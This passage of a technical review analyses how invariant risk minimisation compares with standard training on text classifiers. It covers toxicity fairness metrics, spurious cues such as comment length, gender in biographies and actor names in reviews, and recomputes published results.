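Let $Y = 1$ if a comment is toxic, $\hat Y = 1$ if the classifier flags it as toxic, and $A = 1$ if it is about the group. Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of comments whether or not they are about the group. The distance from this ideal is

$$\Delta_{DP} = |P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1)|.$$

Equalised odds requires equal error rates instead. Let $f_1$ be the share of harmless comments about the group that the classifier flags, and $m_1$ the share of toxic comments about the group that it misses. The same rates for all other comments are $f_0$ and $m_0$. The distance averages the two differences:

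$$\Delta_{EO} = \tfrac{1}{2}|f_1 - f_0| + \tfrac{1}{2}|m_0 - m_1|.$$

Both distances run from 0 to 100 percentage points, and 0 is the ideal. The published values, with standard deviations over ten runs, are:

| Attribute | $\Delta_{EO}$, ERM | $\Delta_{EO}$, IRM | $\Delta_{DP}$, ERM | $\Delta_{DP}$, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 49.6 ± 3.1 | 29.8 ± 5.3 | 10.3 ± 1.1 | 2.4 ± 2.0 |
| Muslim | 48.8 ± 1.4 | 32.5 ± 4.8 | 9.8 ± 0.7 | 2.0 ± 1.7 |
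| LGBTQ | 38.2 ± 1.7 | 23.6 ± 6.3 | 2.3 ± 1.0 | 4.3 ± 3.2 |
| NeuroDiv | 26.9 ± 2.3 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 5.5 ± 0.9 | 5.4 ± 2.3 |

Adragna and colleagues conclude that IRM's predictions are substantially fairer by both definitions, except for demographic parity in the LGBTQ row.

### Equalised odds and the accuracy columns

Half of the agreeing comments are toxic and about the group, and the other half are harmless and not about it. The accuracy on agreeing comments is therefore $a = 1 - (m_1 + f_0)/2$. In the same way, the accuracy on conflicting comments is $c = 1 - (m_0 + f_1)/2$. Subtracting gives

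$$a - c = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_1 - f_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(m_0 - m_1).$$

This equals the equalised odds distance if both brackets are positive, which means that the classifier flags comments about the group more readily, whether they are harmless or toxic. Going from an agreement rate of 0.85 to one of 0.1 lowers accuracy by $0.75\,(a - c)$, so

$$\Delta_{EO} = \frac{A_{\text{ID}} - A_{\text{OOD}}}{0.75}.$$

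The previous section checked this for the Black group, and the other three groups fit as well:

| Attribute | ERM, calculated | ERM, published | IRM, calculated | IRM, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 49.5 | 49.6 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Muslim | 48.1 | 48.8 | 32.1 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 38.3 | 38.2 | 24.3 | 23.6 |
| NeuroDiv | 26.7 | 26.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |

The largest difference is 1.3 points and the others are below 0.7. The match also supports the assumption about signs, because if a bracket were negative, the published distance would exceed the calculated one by the bracket's full size.

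So the fairness gain and the smaller drop in accuracy are one finding. Citing the accuracy table as evidence of robustness and the equalised odds columns as separate evidence of fairness counts that finding twice.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove a general version of this link. If only a group's share of the positive cases changes, the overall true positive rate changes linearly with that share, with a slope equal to the gap between the groups' true positive rates. In the toxicity experiment, the group's share of the toxic comments falls from 85% to 10%, and its share of the harmless ones rises from 15% to 90%. The classifier's accuracy on each kind of comment therefore falls by 0.75 times the gap between the groups' accuracies on that kind.

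The equalised odds distance should not change with the agreement rate. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove this for any shift that changes how common the label is within each group but leaves the distribution of inputs for a given label and group unchanged. Resampling the comments is such a shift. In principle, one could therefore measure the distance on held-out training comments and predict the accuracy on the reversed mix as $A_{\text{ID}} - 0.75\,\Delta_{EO}$, without building a reversed test set. This requires group labels and enough conflicting comments, which make up 15% of the held-out data here. On a different website, the wording of the comments would probably change too, and the prediction could fail.

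### A perfect classifier with an 80-point gap

In the test environment, 10% of the comments about the group are toxic, compared with 90% of the others. A perfect classifier flags exactly the toxic comments, so its demographic parity distance is 80 points. An invariant predictor that was right on 80.3% of every type of comment, the heuristic upper bound from the previous section, would have a distance of about 48 points. A classifier that flags nothing has a distance of zero, so a low distance on this test set doesn't show that a classifier is good.

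The distance also follows from the two group accuracies. Writing out how often the classifier flags each kind of comment gives

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = 0.8 + 0.2a - 1.8c,$$

and $\Delta_{DP}$ is the absolute value, $|0.8 + 0.2a - 1.8c|$. With the sign kept, a classifier that only looks at the attribute scores +100 points and a perfect one scores −80. A model that improves steadily from the first to the second has to pass through zero on the way, at a point where it is still mediocre.

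| Attribute | ERM, calculated | ERM, published | IRM, calculated | IRM, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +20.7 | 10.3 | −2.2 | 2.4 |
| Muslim | +19.6 | 9.8 | +0.4 | 2.0 |
| LGBTQ | +4.7 | 2.3 | −8.1 | 4.3 |
| NeuroDiv | −11.2 | 5.5 | −11.5 | 5.4 |

The calculated values are about twice the published ones for ERM in every row and for IRM in the last two. IRM's averages for Black and Muslim are so close to zero that individual runs probably fell on both sides of it. In that case, the average of the absolute values is larger than the absolute value of the average, so these two cells are inconclusive.

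Calculation revealed this discrepancy, but only the original code could explain it for certain. The in-distribution column did not cause it, because the test environment's accuracy and equalised odds distance give the same results without that column. The program would have halved the values if it used joint probabilities such as $P(\hat Y = 1, A = 0)$ instead of conditional ones, since half of the comments are about the group, or if it mistakenly included the factor of one half from the equalised odds formula. Either way, halving every value does not change the comparison between ERM and IRM.

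The sign of each gap matters more for that comparison. ERM flagged comments about Black people about 21 points more often than other comments, even though those comments were toxic far less often in this environment. Adragna and colleagues treat the LGBTQ row as the exception. There, ERM flagged comments about the group slightly more often than other comments, when it should have flagged them far less often, and IRM flagged them less often. IRM's larger gap is therefore a step towards the perfect classifier's −80.

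The same two models also look very different on the training mix, where the formula becomes $-0.7 + 1.7a - 0.3c$ and gives about 75 points for ERM in the Black row and 58 for IRM. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier that is better than chance in both groups generally cannot satisfy demographic parity at two different sets of label rates. Their theorem has an exception for rates that change in a particular proportion, but the exception cannot apply here because the toxicity rate falls in one group and rises in the other.

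Which fairness measure is suitable depends partly on how the data arose. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) considers counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction would have been the same if the person's group had been different. Under the paper's assumptions, this requirement coincides with equalised odds when the data were selected according to the label, and with demographic parity when the label was measured with error. Adragna and colleagues selected comments by toxicity and group, which is a reason to use equalised odds. But if annotators also judged comments about minorities more harshly, the labels contain measurement error, and equalising error rates against those biased labels would be a questionable goal.

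### When fairness and accuracy improve together

Adragna and colleagues suggest that fairness and accuracy may be aligned under some distribution shifts, and leave the conditions to future work. For their own design, the conditions follow from the straight line. Let $M$ be the accuracy at an agreement rate of 0.5, where the attribute is useless. Then

$$A(q) = M + (q - 0.5)\,\Delta_{EO}.$$

If $M$ stays the same, each one-point reduction in the equalised odds distance lowers ID accuracy by 0.35 points and raises OOD accuracy by 0.4 points. In the Black row, the distance fell by 19.5 points, which accounts for 7.8 of the 9.9 points that IRM gained. The other 2.1 came from a higher $M$. In the NeuroDiv row, the distance fell by 2.9 points, which would have raised accuracy by 1.2 points, but $M$ fell by 1.7, so IRM was slightly less accurate despite being slightly fairer. At any agreement rate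 above 0.5, a smaller distance would have lowered accuracy unless $M$ rose enough to compensate.

Makar and D'Amour found a similar pattern in chest X-rays, with sex as the attribute. They resampled a public dataset so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy ones were men, and tested on six mixes in which these shares ranged from 10% to 95%. An ordinary network performed best on the training mix, but its performance fell fastest as the test mix moved away from it. Of the four models they trained, those that violated equalised odds less had a more stable loss across the mixes.

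Demographic parity did not behave this way. A model trained to equalise predictions between men and women had a smaller parity gap than the most robust model, but its loss varied more because it had learned to use sex in the opposite direction. The robustness penalty brought the model closer to equalised odds than a penalty that enforced equalised odds directly. Makar and D'Amour think this is because the direct penalty has to compare men and women separately among sick and healthy patients, which leaves few images per comparison in each training batch.

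They assume that the disease and the patient's sex produce the image. With comments, annotators read the text before choosing the label. The argument about stable accuracy still holds in the toxicity experiment because the resampling kept the texts for each label and group the same, but those texts may change on real forums.

A fairness method can also seem to improve accuracy because the model it is compared with was trained on the wrong mix of data. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) give the example of a hospital model whose training data contain 10% minority patients, although the region it will serve has 30%. A fairness constraint may then raise accuracy simply by giving these patients more weight. Asiaee and Aryan recommend reweighting the ordinary model's training data towards the target population before comparing that model with a fair one,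 but only partially when the minority sample is small.

Their correction changes only the group sizes, which are already equal in the toxicity experiment. The equivalent for that experiment would be an ERM model that gives conflicting comments more weight. Adragna and colleagues did not include one, so their table cannot show whether IRM improves on simple reweighting.

### Telling the model which group a comment is about

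IRM's gain in OOD accuracy was far smaller than full invariance would allow, so Adragna and colleagues checked whether invariance explained it at all. They repeated the experiment with one extra input, a 0 or 1 that states whether the comment is about the group. A model that relies on the group should now do worse on the reversed mix, and a model that ignores it should stay where it was. The OOD accuracies were:

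| Attribute | ERM, text only | ERM, with attribute | IRM, text only | IRM, with attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2 | 38.8 | 58.1 | 56.0 |
| Muslim | 48.6 | 40.2 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| LGBTQ | 55.7 | 41.3 | 60.5 | 58.4 |
| NeuroDiv | 63.0 | 47.0 | 62.5 | 56.8 |

ERM lost about 12 points on average and IRM about 3. If we treat the ten runs as independent, IRM's losses in the first three rows are within 1.5 standard errors of zero. Its 5.7-point loss in the NeuroDiv row is about six standard errors from zero, so IRM did use the attribute there.

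The NeuroDiv row also helps to explain why IRM had no advantage in the original table. ERM lost the most in this row, 16 points, which is consistent with it having been unable to identify these comments reliably from their wording. Once ERM was given the group, it relied on that information, and IRM was 9.8 points ahead.

IRM nearly ignores the attribute when it is given, yet its equalised odds distance is around 30 points for Black and Muslim. One possible reason is that the training environments differ more visibly in a clean indicator of the group than in the noisy traces of it in the wording. IRM could then suppress the indicator and still keep some of the traces.

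### Summed and averaged word vectors

To find out which stable feature IRM had learned, Adragna and colleagues replaced the comment embeddings with FastText word vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. One version adds up the vectors of all the words in a comment, and the other takes their average. For a comment of $n$ words, the sum is $n$ times the average, so the two point in the same direction and differ only in magnitude. Both versions also included the explicit attribute. Averaged over the four groups, the accuracies were:

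| Encoding | ERM, ID | ERM, OOD | IRM, ID | IRM, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 84.5 | 56.5 | 80.0 | 62.3 |
| Average of word vectors | 85.1 | 12.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

With averaged vectors, ERM did little more than repeat the attribute. Its two accuracies imply that it was right on 99.7% of comments whose label agreed with the attribute and 2.3% of those whose label conflicted with it. IRM's accuracy fell to chance, most likely because it gave every comment the same label. Such a model has a distance of zero on both fairness measures, even though it cannot distinguish insulting comments from harmless ones. Taturyan and colleagues found the same problem with data on criminal defendants, where the least unfair solution from one method they tested was a constant prediction.

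Adragna and colleagues infer that the stable feature was comment length. They argue that the summed and averaged encodings carry the same meaning, but only the sum also reflects the comment's length. Since IRM found a stable feature in the sum but none in the average, length is the best candidate.

The inference is reasonable but not strong, because the sum preserves roughly how many insulting words a comment contains, and that count is a much more sensible feature than the comment's length. A logistic regression on the sum adds up a score for every word, so an insult counts fully however long the comment is. In the average of a hundred-word comment, the same insult counts for a hundredth as much.

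The collapse also looks suspicious, because the averages should contain some stable information about toxicity. A comment full of insults surely has a different average word vector from a polite one. But the averages are smaller than the sums by a factor of $n$, so a classifier needs proportionally larger weights to use them, which the regularisation discourages. The attribute is 0 or 1, so the model can use it without such large weights. The model may have failed to learn from the averages because they were so small.

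It is also unclear how far the result applies to the main experiment. The Sentence-BERT model used there averages the network's outputs over the words of a comment, so its embeddings do not grow with length as a sum does. The network could still encode length in some other way. Training a classifier on word count alone or cutting all comments to the same length would have been a more direct test.

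Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) provide some outside support for length as a useful cue. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, they found that toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages tended to be shorter and that their networks were sensitive to length. When they added harmless texts that mention groups such as gay people or Muslims, they found it especially important to balance these additions by length.

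### Stable, but neither causal nor necessarily acceptable

If IRM did use length, it relied on a feature that Adragna and colleagues call "clearly not a cause of toxicity", since shortening a polite comment does not make it rude. But nothing in the training data would have ruled length out, because both environments came from the same archive and the resampling changed only how often toxicity and the group went together. Any other property of toxic comments on these news sites could pass as invariant, including insults, punctuation habits and the number of words.

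More training environments of the same kind would not have helped. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) notes that a hidden common cause can keep a feature's relation to the label stable across all observed environments. Anger might be such a cause here if it makes people write both briefly and rudely. To expose length as unreliable, the training data would need at least one environment where length relates differently to toxicity.

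Adragna and colleagues expect their model to do worse on Twitter, which limits comment length. In *SWSR* (2021), a collection of comments from the Chinese platform Weibo, sexist comments were on average 50% longer than the rest. Sexism is only one kind of toxicity, but a classifier that had learned from Wikipedia to associate short comments with toxicity would make mistakes there.

Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, describes what can happen when a model relies on article length in one dataset and is then tested on another. A language model was trained on a collection of Urdu news in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. It did very well on held-out articles from the same collection. In a second collection, fake and real articles were about equally common and both averaged 160 to 170 words. The model labelled 99.7% of these articles as fake, so its accuracy was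 about 50%. The collections also differ in topics and sources, but a model that used length to identify fake articles would produce this result.

Even a feature that is stable across environments might be a poor basis for a decision. Choraria and colleagues connect IRM with group sufficiency, which requires a given score to mean the same probability of the label in every group, rather than with equalised odds. In the toxicity experiment, the groups in that connection are the training environments, not the people the comments are about. If mentions of Islam had predicted toxicity equally well in both environments, IRM could have used them and wrongly flagged harmless comments about Muslims as often as ERM did. IRM reduced the equalised odds distance because Adragna and colleagues had made the link between group and toxicity vary between the environments. Comment length raises a similar concern.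 If people writing in a second language tend to write shorter comments, a moderation system that treats short comments as more likely to be toxic would remove more of their harmless ones, and a fairness measure for the four groups in this experiment might not detect it.

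## Text classifiers in 2026: three kinds of shortcut, gendered biographies and actor names

The toxicity experiment tested one kind of misleading cue, created by resampling. In natural text, a cue and a label can become linked in several ways, and Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether the type of link matters for IRM. They compared ERM and IRMv1 on three text collections with three kinds of cue, then on biographies and film reviews with more realistic cues.

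Their classifier uses DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and a linear layer to turn those numbers into a prediction. They train only the linear layer, so both methods use the same features and differ only in their objective. This makes the comparison clean, but practitioners often fine-tune the whole language model (train it further on the task), which could give different results.

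### Three ways for a cue to mislead

The three tasks are predicting whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics an article from the AG News collection covers, and whether an IMDB film description is of a thriller or a romance. In each task, a cue predicts the label in two training environments, more strongly in one than the other, but is misleading in the test set.

Researchers can create the cue from the label, as in Colored MNIST. Grunenwald and colleagues first gave 20% of the training texts a wrong label. A program then inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun" for the book reviews, before common words like "the" and "of". The inserted word matches the label in 70% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 0% in the test set.

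With confounding, a hidden factor influences both the label and the cue. For example, a bookshop's promotion of certain books might bring their reviews more "helpful" votes and also add a slogan to each review. The slogan would then predict helpfulness, although neither causes the other. In the experiment, a hidden variable biases some of the labels, and the inserted word indicates its value with an error rate of 1% in one training environment and 10% in the other. In the test set, the word always indicates the wrong value, and the labels are the original, unbiased ones.

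Selection bias arises when a dataset contains only some of the examples. If an archive keeps mostly helpful reviews that praise a book and unhelpful reviews that criticise it, praise predicts helpfulness there even if the two are unrelated elsewhere. Grunenwald and colleagues used star ratings to select book reviews in this way. In training, 70% and 90% of the reviews fit the pattern, and in the test set none did. For news articles and film descriptions, they used text length as the cue.

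### Nine pairs of results

These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Cue | Task | ERM, ID | IRM, ID | ERM, OOD | IRM, OOD | ID cost | OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 | 5.6 | 55.5 |
| Label-generated | AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 | 4.1 | 38.1 |
| Label-generated | IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 | 2.2 | 58.1 |
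| Confounding | Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 | 3.6 | 13.7 |
| Confounding | AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 | 11.7 | 45.5 |
| Confounding | IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Selection | Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 | 5.5 | 17.7 |
| Selection | AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Selection | IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 | 7.8 | 49.2 |

IRM lowered in-distribution accuracy and raised out-of-distribution accuracy in all nine settings, but the size of the drop was a poor predictor of the size of the gain. On the film descriptions, in-distribution accuracy fell by 2.2 points both when the label generated the cue and when a confounder did, yet the out-of-distribution gain was the largest in the table in the first case and the smallest in the second. Over all nine settings, the correlation between drop and gain is 0.35, which could easily be chance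 with so few pairs.

The gain depends mainly on how far ERM falls. ERM's OOD accuracy ranges from 11.7% to 75.6%, while IRM's stays between 63.8% and 83.6%.

Tuning may have helped IRM a little. Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda = 100$ because it most often gave the best or nearly the best OOD accuracy in a preliminary search, which is a form of oracle selection. Using one value for all nine settings limits the advantage, and the exact value often mattered little. For Amazon reviews with a label-generated cue and 20% label noise, OOD accuracy rose only from 63.5% at $\lambda = 50$ to 67.8% at $\lambda = 125$. But for news articles selected by length, with the same label noise, it fell from 79.7% at $\lambda = 100$ to 61.2% at $\lambda = 125$.

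In the search results, unlike in the table above, ERM beat IRM under confounding on all three tasks, at every noise level and every $\lambda$ tried. ERM scored at least 73.8% in these runs, far higher than in the main comparison, so the search probably used an easier version of the confounding test. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the gains under confounding are less certain than the other six gains.

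### What reversal and label noise contribute

A cue that is wrong every time is the worst case for ERM. The break-even formula from the coloured digits gives an idea of how much this matters. Take the Amazon reviews with a label-generated cue. If the ID set mixes the two training environments equally, its agreement rate is 0.8, and the break-even rate is

$$q^* = 0.8 \times \frac{55.5}{55.5 + 5.6} = 0.73.$$

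ERM is then the better choice when the inserted word matches the label more than 73% of the time. If the word were unrelated to the label instead of reversed, IRM would lead by about 17 points rather than 55.5. For the Amazon reviews selected by star rating, the break-even rate is 61%, and IRM would lead by only about 3 points if the cue were uninformative.

These figures are rough, because Grunenwald and colleagues do not specify the agreement rate or the label noise of their ID set. With an agreement rate of 0.7 or 0.9 instead of 0.8, the first break-even rate would be 0.64 or 0.82. The formula does not apply to the confounding rows, where the labels change along with the cue. It is also doubtful for the news articles with a label-generated cue, where IRM scored 2.9 points higher on the reversed test set than in distribution. Something other than the cue probably changed, perhaps the label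 noise.

Label noise matters about as much as the reversal. The search results show OOD accuracy with a label-generated cue at four noise levels, averaged over cue strengths, with $\lambda = 100$ for IRM:

| Label noise | Amazon, ERM | Amazon, IRM | AG News, ERM | AG News, IRM | IMDB, ERM | IMDB, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.2 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 73.3 | 51.6 | 68.5 |
| 10% | 24.8 | 67.1 | 64.5 | 78.2 | 35.0 | 71.6 |
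| 20% | 11.2 | 67.2 | 41.0 | 80.2 | 14.9 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 6.1 | 67.2 | 30.9 | 80.5 | 7.5 | 73.8 |

As with the coloured digits, noise makes the content less predictive but leaves the cue just as reliable. ERM therefore relies more on the cue as noise increases, while IRM changes little. Without noise, ERM beat IRM on the news articles even though the cue was fully reversed, presumably because an article's content reveals its topic so well.

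Label noise may also explain why selection bias hurt ERM so much more on IMDB than on the other two tasks. In the main comparison, ERM's OOD accuracy was 54.4% on Amazon and 75.6% on AG News, close to its search results without label noise (55.5% and 75.4%). On IMDB it was 20.9%, close to the search result with 20% noise (20.0%). If the noise levels differed, the selection rows of the main table are not directly comparable.

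An earlier experiment supports the idea that reversal alone does not produce large gains. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, Dranker, He and Belinkov studied natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They put an artificial token in front of the second sentence. The token matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, the same strengths as Grunenwald and colleagues used. But they added no label noise, and they fine-tuned all of BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT, on about 549,000 sentence pairs.

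When the token was always wrong, ERM scored 79.2% and IRM 83.5%. IRM therefore gained 4.3 points, after losing 1.2 points ID. A model trained without the tokens scored 88.9%, so IRM recovered less than half of the accuracy that ERM lost to the misleading token. The break-even rate is 0.63. At an agreement rate of 0.33, the formula predicts 85.1% for ERM and 87.1% for IRM, close to the 85.2% and 87.2% that Dranker and colleagues measured.

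### How different the environments must be

Grunenwald and colleagues also varied how much the cue's strength differed between training environments, keeping the average at 0.85. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start dropping the cue, and OOD accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the same pattern with coloured digits. They also let the label noise differ between environments, which made the shape of the digit an unstable feature too. IRM performed well when the noise rates differed by 5 percentage points, scoring 70.4% on the reversed test set, but its accuracy fell to about 50% when they differed by 10 points, as much as the reliability of colour did. The cue therefore has to vary more than the features a classifier should use, and natural environments may not meet this condition.

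In a text version of the test, Choe and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels, then ended most positive sentences with a full stop and most negative ones with an exclamation mark. ERM scored 76.5% in distribution and 30.4% with the punctuation reversed, while IRM scored 59.9% and 61.4%. Most of IRM's 16.6-point drop in distribution was unavoidable, since a model trained without the added punctuation scored 62.3%. The numbers are imprecise because the three test sets together contain 873 sentences. Choe and colleagues also used the reversed test set to choose their settings.

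### Gender in biographies

Inserted words and punctuation marks are easy to control but artificial. For a more natural cue, Grunenwald and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. They trained a classifier to distinguish a majority-male profession from a majority-female one. The classifier does not receive gender as a separate input but can infer it from names and pronouns.

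In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of the people have the gender that is typical of their profession. In the test set nobody does, so every physician is a woman and every nurse a man. The training labels contain 25% noise, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1,000. OOD accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over three runs, were:

| Professions | ERM | IRM | OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|
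| Attorney / paralegal | 8.4 ± 0.6 | 47.1 ± 0.5 | 38.8 ± 0.7 |
| Professor / psychologist | 22.5 ± 0.5 | 79.6 ± 1.4 | 57.1 ± 1.3 |
| Chiropractor / psychologist | 33.9 ± 3.0 | 77.4 ± 1.4 | 43.5 ± 4.4 |
| Chiropractor / nurse | 41.9 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 3.2 | 31.7 ± 5.2 |
| Physician / nurse | 35.0 ± 0.5 | 83.6 ± 0.9 | 48.6 ± 1.1 |
| DJ / nurse | 47.1 ± 2.4 | 91.7 ± 1.4 | 44.6 ± 1.1 |
| Rapper / psychologist | 39.8 ± 2.3 | 79.4 ± 4.5 | 39.6 ± 3.7 |
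| DJ / paralegal | 74.9 ± 1.2 | 81.5 ± 14.1 | 6.6 ± 13.2 |
| Rapper / paralegal | 77.3 ± 3.0 | 86.9 ± 3.5 | 9.6 ± 0.5 |
| Rapper / nurse | 52.7 ± 1.8 | 87.0 ± 2.8 | 34.3 ± 4.3 |

Average accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM, but the results were weak for two pairs of occupations. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM gained 38.8 points but still scored below 50%. A classifier that ignored gender should get at least half of a balanced test set right, so IRM was probably still using gender to some extent. For DJs and paralegals, the standard deviation of the gain was twice the gain, and three runs are too few to establish that IRM helped.

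DistilBERT represents the biographies of the two professions similarly in the first five pairs and differently in the last five. The average gain was 43.9 points for the similar pairs and 26.9 for the others. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to rely on gender when the professions are hard to tell apart by other means. This is plausible, but the difference comes mostly from two pairs, DJ/paralegal and rapper/paralegal. The other three dissimilar pairs gained 39.5 points on average, close to the average for the similar pairs.

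None of these ten comparisons includes an ID accuracy, so readers can't calculate how much ID accuracy IRM lost or where the break-even rate lies. The only ID figure for the biographies comes from a single ERM run with six professions, which scored 89.7% in distribution and 70.6% with gender reversed. Only about a quarter of its predictions followed the misleading gender cue, so ERM relied on gender much less in this test than in most of the two-profession tests.

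### Actor names in film reviews

A language model may already associate an actor with good or bad films before it is trained to classify reviews, which makes the actor's name harder to separate from the rest of a review. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, built a test with actor names, called ActorCorr, from IMDB reviews. Their program replaces the names of actors in a review with the name of a chosen actor, so that one actor appears mostly in positive reviews and another mostly in negative ones.

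A few examples are enough to create the shortcut. When Eshuijs and colleagues inserted such names into 0.3% of the training reviews, the language model GPT-2 was 33 percentage points less accurate on reviews with the misleading actor than on the originals. At 1%, it misclassified every review with the misleading actor.

Grunenwald and colleagues inserted names into 5% of the reviews, with Morgan Freeman as the positive actor and Adam Sandler as the negative one. The name agrees with the sentiment in all of these cases in one training environment and in 85% in the other. At test time, each review appears in its original form, with the agreeing actor and with the misleading actor. The pooled OOD accuracy covers all three versions. For ERM and for IRM with $\lambda = 100$, the results in percent were:

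| Test data | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 75.5 | 73.3 |
| Original reviews | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Agreeing actor | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Misleading actor | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| Pooled OOD | 73.9 | 70.4 |

IRM lost 2.2 points of pooled accuracy in distribution and another 3.5 out of distribution, but its accuracy depended much less on the actor's name. Switching from the agreeing to the misleading actor lowered ERM's accuracy by 29.6 points and IRM's by only 5.5. ERM led by 14.4 points on reviews where the name helped, and IRM led by 9.7 on reviews where it misled. The pooled figure weights the two kinds of review equally, so ERM's larger lead outweighs IRM's. Among reviews with an inserted name, the break-even agreement rate is 0.40, so IRM is more accurate only if the name points to the wrong sentiment more than 60% of the time.

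IRM also lost 4.3 points on the original reviews, where no inserted name could help ERM, so it must have discarded useful information about sentiment. This probably also explains most of the 2.2-point gap in ID accuracy. Only 5% of the training reviews contain an inserted name, so if the ID set is similar, ERM's better use of those names accounts for about 0.6 points of the gap. One possible reason for the rest is that DistilBERT was frozen. The linear layer can ignore an actor's name only by ignoring the parts of the representation that encode it, and these may also encode praise or criticism.

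A lighter penalty avoids much of this loss. The next table shows how accuracy changes when the misleading actor replaces the original text, separately for negative and positive reviews. Eshuijs and colleagues measure sensitivity as the average of the two drops, which they call the anti-correlated accuracy change. The last column shows the average of their absolute values.

| Method | Pooled OOD | Drop, negative reviews | Drop, positive reviews | Average drop | Average ignoring signs |
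|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| IRM, λ = 25 | 74.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6 | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 | 10.0 |

At $\lambda = 10$, IRM's pooled accuracy is 0.6 points above ERM's, which is within the variation between runs. Heavier penalties lower it steadily. The average drop, which measures sensitivity to the names, keeps shrinking up to $\lambda = 100$, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. At that setting, inserting Adam Sandler's name makes the model more accurate on positive reviews, so it has started to use his name in the opposite direction. If the signs are ignored, the model is least sensitive at $\lambda = 75$, and higher penalties bring some of the sensitivity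 back.

The best penalty also depends on how common the cue is. With names in 10% of the reviews, $\lambda = 10$ gave the highest pooled accuracy. With names in 25%, $\lambda = 50$ raised pooled accuracy from ERM's 71.7% to 72.8% and cut the average drop from 29.1 to 11.5 points. Grunenwald and colleagues report ID accuracy only for ERM and $\lambda = 100$, so the effect of the lighter penalties on ID accuracy is unknown.

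### Natural biases and natural environments

In all these experiments, the researchers chose how strongly the cue varied between environments. Dranker and colleagues did this too, but with a bias already in the data. Annotators who write a contradicting sentence often use words such as "not", so a classifier can guess the label from the second sentence alone. Dranker and colleagues trained a model to do this, then used its confident guesses to sort the sentence pairs by whether the guess agreed or conflicted with the label. They mixed the two groups to create training environments with agreement rates of 0.7 and 0.9. The environments came from this resampling, although Grunenwald and colleagues describe them as natural genres of text.

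IRM scored 91.4% on agreeing examples, 6.0 points below ERM, and 65.1% on conflicting examples, 2.5 points above it. The break-even rate is therefore only 0.29. On examples without a clear bias, IRM scored 1.8 points below ERM. For a second bias, word overlap between the two sentences, IRM's gain on conflicting examples was smaller than the variation between runs. IRM did no better than ERM on two separate test sets designed to expose such shortcuts.

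Several differences could explain why these gains are so much smaller than those of Grunenwald and colleagues. Dranker and colleagues added no label noise, fine-tuned the whole network and chose their settings without looking at reversed data. The conflicting examples are also harder, since human annotators disagreed about them more often. In follow-up tests, IRM did better with more training data and with a larger share of biased examples, though some runs on smaller training sets fell to near-chance accuracy.

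*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) used different windows of time as naturally occurring environments. The researchers fine-tuned classifiers, including DistilBERT for text, on older data and tested them on newer data. In classifying news headlines by topic, ERM scored 79.4% on the training years and 70.4% on later years, while IRM scored 78.4% and 70.2%. In classifying research papers by subject from their titles alone, ERM scored 53.8% and 45.9%, while IRM scored 46.3% and 35.8%. IRM was less accurate than ERM on both tasks in both periods, and the largest gap was about 10 points, on the later papers.

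More than one cue changes over time. Yao and colleagues mention that "neural network attack" was once a computer security phrase and then spread to machine learning. The shares of the categories can also change, and Grunenwald and colleagues identify this as a problem for IRM when the label influences the text. Suppose the word "detective" appears in 60% of thriller descriptions and 20% of romance descriptions. If both genres are equally common, a description with this word is a thriller with probability 0.75. If only a fifth of the films are thrillers, the probability is 0.43. Descriptions of each genre have not changed, but IRM would treat the word as unstable and might discard it. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the classes balanced in every environment.

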